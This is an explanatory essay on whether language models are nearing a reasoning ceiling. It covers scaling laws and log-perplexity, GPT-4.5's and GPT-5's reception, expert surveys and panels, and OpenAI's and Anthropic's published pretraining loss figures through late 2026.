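# Are Language Models Near a Ceiling on Reasoning, and What Would a Plateau Mean for Language-Understanding Research?

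## What a ceiling on reasoning would be, and how one could be detected

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and it can write an answer of any length by picking one and repeating the step. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. A recurring claim is that these models are close to a limit in reasoning, which means reaching an answer through several dependent steps, as in a proof, a plan or a program, rather than recalling it. The claim gained force in February 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 got a lukewarm reception. People who make it often use "plateau" and "ceiling" interchangeably, but a plateau is a lasting slowdown or stop in improvement, while a ceiling is a level that a method cannot pass however much anyone spends on it. Improvement can slow or stop well below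 any ceiling, for instance because the money runs out.

The claim matters to natural-language understanding (NLU), a term for both the ability to work out what language means and the research field that tries to give machines that ability. Understanding even a plain sentence can take inference. Someone who reads that Maria left the ice cream on the counter overnight has to infer that it melted, so a limit on reasoning would also limit understanding. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper behind much of the later spending on large models, also links the two. It studies language partly because most reasoning tasks can be expressed as text. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argues in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that the paper measured the wrong thing, because predicting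 the words in a sentence does not amount to comprehending it. If Marcus is right, a model could keep improving at mathematics for years without settling the central question of NLU.

### From prediction to reasoning

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model predicts each next token across a very large body of text. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model gains some reasoning ability from pretraining, since the last line of a worked sum is hard to predict without getting the sum right. The resulting base model only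 continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

Post-training covers everything after that. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human ratings. For mathematics and code it can come from an automatic check, so nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program tests the results, and training makes the steps behind the correct attempts more likely.

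This kind of training produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube" and then gives a line-by-line justification, which includes the claim that white sugar looks dark once it is in coffee. A reasoning model checks a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle against the clues before answering "coffee bean". Writing out the steps helps because each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one, so later steps can use the results of earlier ones.

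All this writing uses test-time compute, which is the computation done when a model is used. The term covers many parallel attempts as well as longer thinking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and test-time compute rather than from larger models alone. A stall in pretraining would therefore not show whether reasoning had stalled.

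### Log-perplexity and the scaling law

The usual yardstick for pretraining is log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss or simply loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt it as a common measure of progress, as Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, explains. For a text of n tokens it is

L = −(1/n) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token of the text, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives the four words probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.02. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 3.00, 0.92 and 3.91, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 2.53. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability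 of 0.08 would score 2.19. No model could get to zero on sentences like this one, because people also really like coffee, and trains, and nothing in the first three words tells which it will be.

That unpredictability is why the scaling law, a fitted formula for how loss falls as training grows, needs two terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

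L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is compute (or model size or amount of data), and A and α are positive constants that researchers estimate from training runs. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even at unlimited scale. The rest is the reducible loss, which shrinks as a power of C. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, interpret the irreducible loss as the randomness of the text and the reducible loss as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

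The exponent α determines how quickly the reducible loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 0.05, but their formula had no floor, so it describes the whole loss and not just the part above L∞. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the whole loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11 percent. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute the low estimate to the missing floor, the small size of the models, and a parameter count that left out some of the parameters. With a floor in the formula, they get about 0.18. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, derive an exponent of one sixth from theory and find that it fits two families of models.

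| Source of the exponent | α | Reducible loss left after 10× compute | After 100× | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (floor taken as zero) | 0.05 | 89% | 79% | about 1,000,000× |
| Liu and Gore | 0.167 | 68% | 46% | 64× |
| Pearce and Song | 0.178 | 66% | 44% | about 49× |

The correction makes scaling appear to need far less compute, but each equal proportional cut in the reducible loss still requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Steady gains therefore need exponentially growing compute. If α is one sixth, a developer who starts with one unit of compute and adds nine more cuts the reducible loss by 32 percent. Adding another nine cuts the remaining reducible loss by only 10 percent. On a chart of loss against compute, this looks like a plateau even though the scaling law has held exactly.

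### Four claims inside one word

Arguments for a plateau tend to mix different kinds of evidence. In November 2024, Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* moved from reports of disappointing gains in OpenAI's next large model to diminishing returns from size, and then to the need for better reasoning about abstract concepts. Marcus cited price wars, false statements, spelling mistakes and a badly labelled bicycle. These arguments involve at least four claims, any of which can be true while the others are false: that loss has stopped falling, that scores have stopped rising, that each gain costs too much, and that models remain unable to do some kind of task.

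Whether loss has stopped falling seems the easiest to check, by training a series of models with more and more compute and testing them on the same unseen text. Comparisons between companies are less reliable because their tokens and training data differ, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. But even within one company, a bend in the curve is weak evidence of a stall. On the usual logarithmic axes, a pure power law is a straight line, while a power law with a floor bends as it nears the floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted a set of open models both ways and found that leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. Telling an ordinary bend from a real stall therefore requires a good estimate of the floor, and few exist. Pearce and Song list two, 1.69 and 1.82, both fitted to the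 results of the same 2022 experiments. For a model with a loss of 1.95, the lower estimate leaves about twice as much room for improvement as the higher one. Recent results don't suggest a stall. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's published loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

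A model that reached the floor would have hit a ceiling in the strict sense, since *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows formally that no increase in model size or data lowers the floor. But the ceiling would be on prediction, not necessarily on reasoning. Text is unpredictable partly because a writer may choose either "hence" or "therefore", and even a flawless mathematician could not guess which. Other abilities can also keep improving as a model approaches the floor. Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate images and then fine-tuned them to classify images, and classification kept improving with model size after the loss on generation had levelled off.

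A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Scores can stop rising because the models have stopped improving or because the test has no room left. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically tied and close to the highest possible score, and stagnated when they are tied but well below it. Only stagnation suggests a plateau in ability, and even then the cause may be noise or flawed questions.

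Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in one study came out as saturated. The study's index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the margin of error, but ignores how high the scores are. On a test of 400 questions, five models scoring between 92 and 95 percent get an index of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect tie, and five models scoring between 37 and 40 percent get 0.96. So the count probably includes some tests on which scores have stopped rising well below the maximum. Better evidence of a plateau in scores would be a series of new models, with their post-training and test-time compute included, failing to improve on several sound tests where much higher scores were still possible.

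Loss is a poor substitute for such evidence. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. The relationship is much closer among models with the same pretraining data, where equal loss goes with equal capability, according to work reviewed in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). Post-training then weakens the relationship again. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast reasoning models that anyone can download improved when the loss of the underlying base model stayed the same. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single ability score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, they improved about half as fast as the best such models did overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent.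 Scores would therefore probably keep rising even if loss did not change for a year.

The complaint about cost is partly true by construction, because the scaling law has always included diminishing returns. It would be news if a given gain cost more than the law predicts, or was no longer worth what it cost. The exponent implies neither. Liu and Gore argue that the exponent is fixed for current designs but that better architecture and data could improve the coefficient A. With an exponent of one sixth, cutting A by 10 percent helps as much as using 1.9 times the compute. The relevant evidence is what developers spend on each step of improvement and what customers will pay for it. A company might stop scaling on those grounds while the law still held, so progress could plateau without being near a ceiling.

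The claim that some kind of task stays out of reach is the closest of the four to a claim about a ceiling, and it can be true even while loss falls smoothly. Henighan and colleagues saw a small case of this in 2020, when they trained models on computer-generated mathematics problems and tested them on harder ones. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only to the extent that they also did better on problems as hard as those in training. Experiments like this, which make one kind of problem gradually harder and hold the rest constant, are the right way to test for a ceiling. To support the claim, the failure has to persist with bigger models, further post-training and more test-time compute, and the 2020 study tested only bigger models. Even repeated failures would not prove the claim, because a single later success would refute it, unless there were also a mathematical proof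 that the method cannot work.

A limit that most experts agree on may still be temporary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, listed things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including solving mathematics and science problems that need "novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning". In mathematics, that judgement was out of date within a year.

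## How GPT-4.5 was received, and what experts concluded about scaling

Talk of a plateau started before anyone outside OpenAI could use GPT-4.5. In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, quotes the report in The Obsolete Newsletter. That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that Orion would probably be significantly better than the last flagship model. When training finished, employees who had tried it found that it improved on earlier models far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One employee thought it was better at language tasks but perhaps no better at coding, and it looked expensive to run. Employees and outside researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Companies were filling the gap with AI-generated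 text, which made the new model resemble the old ones.

GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 was hard to match, partly because Orion's increase in training compute was smaller. OpenAI has historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each new whole number in the GPT series, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), but outside estimates put Orion at only about 10 times GPT-4. If the scaling law holds with an exponent of one sixth, and we leave aside better data and design, the hundredfold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would remove 54 percent of GPT-3's reducible loss, and the tenfold step to Orion would remove another 15 percent of that original amount. The second improvement would be little more than a quarter the size of the first even if scaling worked exactly as predicted, so one would expect employees to be disappointed whether or not scaling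 had failed.

The reports carried more weight because Ilya Sutskever seemed to agree with them. Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, was perhaps the most influential believer in making models bigger. That November he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." A month later, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", as TechTalks' *Was GPT-4.5 a failure?* recounts. He reasoned that there is "only one internet" and that developers had already used most of the available text.

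A shortage of text limits pretraining, but not necessarily reasoning. Sutskever also stood to gain if size stopped determining who led the field, because his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had much less money than its rivals, as The Obsolete Newsletter points out. Lovely's own conclusion was narrower than the headlines. He thought returns to larger pretraining runs were levelling off, but that o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had introduced in September, offered another way to make progress if it did not prove too expensive.

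### The launch, the price and the scores

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, calling it a "research preview". OpenAI had trained it with more compute and data than any of its earlier releases, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025), but didn't say how much more. In Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI institute Ai2, explains the usual estimate that training took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. This assumes that the model had five times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and learned from twice as much text. Lambert also noticed that the first document OpenAI published that day described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model", and that an updated version left the line out.

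GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. That was 30 times the input price and 15 times the output price of GPT-4o, the model most of them were using, which cost $2.50 and $10. Much of the gap came from how cheap GPT-4o had become. The original GPT-4 had cost $30 and $60 in March 2023, and a version that accepted longer texts had cost twice as much. GPT-4.5 cost only 25 percent more than that longer-text version.

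OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) warned developers that the company might not keep offering the model through its API, the interface that lets other software use it. Less than seven weeks later, on April 14, OpenAI launched the cheaper GPT-4.1 and announced that it would shut off GPT-4.5 in the API on July 14.

The launch post also set GPT-4.5's scores beside those of GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

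| Test | Content | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | freelance programming jobs | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU | general knowledge in many languages | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
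| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all six benchmarks. In mathematics it scored about four times as high, although it answered without a chain of thought. The small model o3-mini more than doubled GPT-4.5's mathematics score, but did badly on factual questions and freelance programming. Readers could conclude from the first two columns of scores that a bigger model was better than a smaller one of the same kind, but those deciding what to buy or build next had reason to look at o3-mini's scores in the last column.

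Even the comparison with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of size. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as a step forward in both pretraining and post-training, and GPT-4o was newer and more refined than GPT-4, the model the tenfold estimate refers to. A clean test would compare models that differed only in compute, but no such pair was commercially available.

### What insiders and early users made of it

"GPT 4.5 really is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm," said Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, according to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*. OpenAI uses all its earlier models to project what the next tenfold increase in scale should bring. Chen said that GPT-4.5 matched the projection, and that it got its name because it was as good as a GPT-4.5 should be. Matching a projection is the right kind of evidence, but OpenAI published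 neither the projection nor the model's loss at the time, and outsiders didn't see a loss curve until 2026.

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, had a more modest view. According to Dow Jones' *OpenAI unveils new ChatGPT 4.5 model* (2025), he wrote that with GPT-4.5 "everything is a little bit better and it's awesome", but that the improvements were hard to point to. He expected little improvement in reasoning and more in areas such as humour, analogy and general knowledge. He then ran polls in which people compared answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o without knowing which was which, and most voters preferred GPT-4o.

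Karpathy offered several possible explanations, which TechTalks quotes. People with good taste may have noticed a real difference but been outvoted, he and other enthusiasts may have imagined it, his examples may have been poor, or the sample may have been too small. OpenAI's own testers, by contrast, preferred GPT-4.5 on 57 to 63 percent of queries. Chen gave figures of 60 percent for everyday use and nearly 70 percent for professional work, and the second figure is higher than any in the launch post. Both results are compatible with a small difference that depends on who is asked and about what, and a vote on style has little to do with reasoning.

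Karpathy's polls may also understate what GPT-4.5's extra compute achieved. Lambert thought it likely that OpenAI had distilled the latest GPT-4o from GPT-4.5, meaning that it had trained the smaller model on the larger one's output. If he was right, voters were comparing GPT-4.5 with a model that already had some of its improvements and that OpenAI could refine faster because it was small. But this was a guess, and OpenAI didn't confirm it.

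Lambert concluded that scaling was not dead but had become less exciting. He had expected the benefits of this round of scaling to be obvious before the costs became painful, but he saw no clear jump in the abilities that people were measuring. He called the model "ahead of its time" because the hardware of early 2025 couldn't run something so large cheaply. He expected most models to be that size, and fast, in as little as a year.

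Others argued about where the money should go. Bob McGrew, Chen's predecessor, wrote that o1 was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems, and that this showed "pre-training isn't the optimal place to spend compute in 2025". He thought reasoning training offered more for the same money until its easy gains ran out, not that pretraining had stopped working. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* reports his view alongside that of Aaron Levie, the chief executive of Box, which stores and manages documents for businesses. Box had tested GPT-4.5 and found it about 20 percent better at pulling the right information out of very large collections. Levie said a bank or a law firm would gladly pay five or ten times more for that, but OpenAI was asking for 15 to 30 times more.

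### Marcus's case against scaling

Gary Marcus argued in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. *CONFIRMED*, which he wrote in November 2024 after the Orion report, expands the argument. Marcus says that adding data and compute to the same basic design brings smaller and smaller improvements. He says it will never cure hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact, because the models work from the statistics of language and have no explicit representation of facts or explicit tools for reasoning about them. He adds that costs keep rising while every company ends up with much the same product, and price wars reduce profits. He concludes that governments and investors should stop relying solely on language models and fund other approaches. After GPT-4.5 launched, his *Hot take* dismissed it as "mostly a nothing burger" and declared that he had been right.

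Marcus was right that returns diminish, but the scaling law already includes this, so he needed evidence that they were worse than predicted. In November he cited a podcast remark by the investor Marc Andreessen and an X post about Orion by the editor of The Information. In February he pointed to remaining errors, the lukewarm tone of people who usually praised OpenAI, and scores that on some measures barely beat a rival's. None of this compares the model with the scaling law's prediction. He was also right that scaling is "not a physical law", since a formula fitted to past models can fail on the next one, but the launch didn't show that it had failed.

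Marcus's argument is strongest on hallucination. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.5 gave false answers to 37.1 percent of the questions, down from 61.8 percent for GPT-4o, so a bigger model did help. However, its correct and false answers add up to 99.6 percent, which suggests that it almost never declined to answer. Its false answers fell because it got more questions right, and it still guessed when it lacked the answer. o1 got 47 percent right and 44 percent wrong, and so apparently declined to answer the remaining 9 percent. A different kind of training could evidently make a model decline somewhat more often when it lacks the answer, without the explicit store of facts that Marcus thinks necessary. That still falls far short of solving the problem, and an error rate above a third on simple questions is hard to call progress towards reliability.

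The economic prediction has had mixed results. OpenAI withdrew the model from developers within five months, which suggests that too few of them found it worth the price. Marcus also noted that shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 8.48 percent on the day he wrote, but that turned out to mean little. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that Nvidia accounted for more than 15 percent of all US stock market gains in 2025, though the experts behind that figure agreed with Marcus that AI was "not yet paying its way". Profits depend on competition and prices as well as ability, so a model could be extremely good at reasoning and still lose money.

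Marcus's conclusion that developers needed a fundamentally different design doesn't follow from the rest of his argument, because they could also keep the design and change the training, as OpenAI had done with o1 two months before he wrote. His article doesn't discuss reasoning models. Part of his position has since become difficult to test, though. He wrote about language models "on their own", while companies increasingly sell models that look things up, run code and check their results with other programs. The success of these systems can be taken to support either the view that language models need explicit tools for reasoning or the view that language models were the hard part.

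### GPT-5 and the compute it did not use

The argument resumed in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*, an article first published in The Conversation, asked whether AI had just plateaued. It found the improvements unspectacular. The model wrote somewhat better code, hallucinated less and followed complicated instructions more closely, but it drew a bad map of North America. It scored 42 percent at best on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while xAI's Grok 4 had reportedly reached 44. The main novelty seemed to be a router that decides how much effort to spend on each question, which the article took as a possible admission that the models themselves could not get much better.

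It is hard to infer a trend from two companies' similar scores in the same summer without knowing what models scored a year earlier. The article's account of how OpenAI built GPT-5 was also partly guesswork, including the suggestion that the new "thinking" model might be existing models that OpenAI queried repeatedly until they gave better answers.

Epoch AI has a different explanation, which makes GPT-5 a much weaker test of scale. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which had not happened before in the series. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training unusually worthwhile. In Epoch AI's example, a developer who would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance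 with $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Post-training a model that size requires many slow experiments and a lot of suitable data, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model, GPT-5, which still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Because GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, it does not show that more compute had stopped helping.

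These estimates cover only the final training run. If experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5. It is also unclear how to count a large model that writes training data for a small one. But Epoch AI found the same pattern across the industry. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its training compute. With an exponent of one sixth, tripling compute cuts the reducible loss by only 17 percent. Much of the apparent failure of scaling in those years may therefore have come from labs not scaling up very far. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is some evidence against this, because it used more than three times GPT-4's compute and did not clearly beat its competitors.

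Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would return to larger training runs with GPT-6, and it did. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and Our World in Data puts its training at about 940 septillion calculations, the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest. Lambert was right that models would get bigger, but it took longer than the one year he forecast. People who declared scaling finished after GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were judging it during a pause in the growth of training runs.

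### The AAAI survey and the AI100 panel

A survey of several hundred researchers seems like better evidence than individual reviews, since any one reviewer can be wrong. The most quoted one comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In it, 76 percent of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks. News stories, including TechSpot's, presented this as the view of 475 AI researchers.

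The details weaken that description. AAAI (2025) did get 475 responses, about 20 percent of them from students. Two thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia, 19 percent worked in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. But they could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If the questions on AGI drew a similar share, the 76 percent is out of roughly 150 to 260 people, who picked the subject because it interested them.

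AAAI published the survey results in March 2025, after a study that began in the summer of 2024. Most respondents therefore probably answered before GPT-4.5 came out, and none could have seen GPT-5. Although people often cite the survey alongside these models, it can't be read as a judgment of either one.

The question also asked about AGI, and someone could expect models to get much better at reasoning for another decade and still doubt that scaling alone would produce it, perhaps because AGI would also need a body or a way to learn from experience. The phrase "current AI approaches" is vague too, since in early 2025 it might or might not have included the new reasoning models. TechSpot's paraphrase, "adding more computing power and data to current AI models", is narrower than the original wording and closer to what Marcus was attacking. The survey does show that his doubts were common.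 Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic of the kind Marcus favours.

The most recent collective judgement comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that asks a panel of experts the same 12 questions every five years. The third panel, 12 members chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, published its findings on November 10, 2026. It concluded that scaling had powered the main advances of the past five years but was now "running into data and compute constraints", which were shifting the frontier towards reasoning and test-time compute. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists this conclusion first among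 the panel's 12 takeaways.

The panel in Constantin's article expects models to keep improving, although the headline, that scaling is "running out of road", suggests a plateau. The panel thinks that new high-quality data is scarce and that compute for the largest models costs too much, and it expects progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It called the pace of the past five years unprecedented, named mathematics and software among the fields that AI was already transforming, and expected equally big surprises in the next five years if the pace held.

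The AI100 and AAAI findings are not independent, because Wooldridge also sat on the AAAI panel, and Peter Norvig, a member of the AI100 panel, contributed to the AAAI chapter on AGI. The survey respondents were a separate group, but the experts who interpreted their answers overlapped with the AI100 panel. The AI100 panel's view of compute is also in tension with GPT-6 Astra, which had set the record for estimated training compute two months before the panel's findings came out. Even if compute is a real constraint, a larger model is still possible if someone is willing to pay for it.

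Expert panels have so far tended to underestimate scaling. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) announces a November 18 talk in which Wooldridge would revisit the 2021 panel's predictions and ask why insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go. That error suggests treating the present panel's forecast as less certain than its account of the past five years, though the panel may still be right about data and costs, which its members know more about than most. The panel seems similarly cautious about its whole report, which it says "will be out of date by the time you read it."

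## What the laboratories' own pretraining measurements show

OpenAI kept the loss of its models secret until November 22, 2026, when Pachocki published figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. The company had tested the base model behind each on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures help competitors. But he wants developers to agree on loss limits that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models, and such limits need a shared measure.

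The values below come from two press reports: 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) from Taiwan and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from China. The last column, e^(−L), converts the average loss L back into the probability that the model typically gave to the right token.

| Model | Year | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
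| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.986 | 37.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.913 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased model | 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% |

The rise from 40 to 47 percent compounds with every token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra gives the correct text a probability about four million times as high as GPT-4 does. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to a predictor. With an ideal code, GPT-4's predictions would compress this text to 1.32 bits per token and GPT-6.2 Astra's to 1.10.

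Pachocki also matches the values to what the models could do. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Below 0.8, OpenAI saw important new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and at about 0.76 its models began to make breakthroughs on open mathematical problems. However, he matched them only after the abilities had appeared. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which value.

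The figures also don't show how close the models are to a ceiling on prediction, because nobody has published a floor for the loss on this text. If the floor were 0.65, the unreleased model would have removed 69 percent of GPT-4's reducible loss, but if it were 0.50, only 44 percent. Pachocki lists the unknown floor as one of the measure's weaknesses.

### Flat until 2026, then steep

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Two years later, o3's loss was only 0.011 lower, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had barely improved on GPT-4's loss. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Sutskever's November 2024 remark about a plateau therefore described OpenAI's main line of models fairly accurately.

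GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a loss 0.037 below GPT-4's. That was about four times GPT-4o's improvement, and OpenAI's later models did not reach the same level until roughly GPT-5.5. So a company willing to train and run a very large model could achieve a lower loss in early 2025. OpenAI then returned to smaller base models, and the loss rose again. Of the base models OpenAI had released by then, GPT-4.5 was the best and the strongest evidence that pretraining could still improve, though some users found it disappointing.

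The figures also allow a rough check of Mark Chen's claim that GPT-4.5 was as good as scaling predicted. A model has reached a loss of 0.732, so the floor can't be higher than that, and GPT-4 had at least 0.181 of reducible loss. With an exponent of one sixth, ten times the compute should have removed 32 percent of it, or at least 0.058. GPT-4.5's loss was only 0.037 lower than GPT-4's. This apparent shortfall is uncertain because the tenfold figure is an outside estimate and the exponent comes from other models and other text. OpenAI may well have used a different exponent in its own projection. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may also hide part of the gain.

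Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the curve, leaving out the unreleased model. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss falls by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. This multiple is uncertain because there are few data points, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as 4 to 10.

Straight lines also obscure uneven progress. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone accounted for 0.073, so progress during most of the slow period was slower than 0.022 a year. The size of the acceleration also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 at 0.019 a year, and GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-4.5 at 0.066 a year, about 3.5 times as fast. That is still a large change, but half the headline figure.

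### Whether the bend is real

Toby Ord, a philosopher who often writes about AI scaling, suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. One reason to doubt the curve is that the test sample is small, as OpenAI admits, and may give a misleading estimate of how well a model predicts code in general. But OpenAI scored every model on the same sample, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the scores together and largely preserve the differences between them. Chance is unlikely to explain why the loss fell with one new model after another in 2026 after hardly changing in the previous three years.

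The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is a more serious problem. Loss is averaged per token, so it depends on where the cuts fall. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected the figures for the change. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens. If it needed 3 percent fewer, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would score 0.941 instead of 0.913. That difference is three times the recorded gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and in the opposite direction. An uncorrected change would therefore make progress in the flat years look smaller than it was. It could not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI switched again, to a tokenizer with shorter tokens.

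Ord also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code would overstate their general progress. Ivanov checked for this effect in his study of downloadable models by measuring their loss on web pages, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures agreed closely, and the study's results changed little whichever one he used. This supports using code as a test text, but it can't rule out that OpenAI in particular shifted its training towards code in 2026.

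A second company's measurements are better evidence, and Anthropic published some on December 4. They appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), whose author, Jared Kaplan, led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. 机器之心 lists the values:

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
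| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

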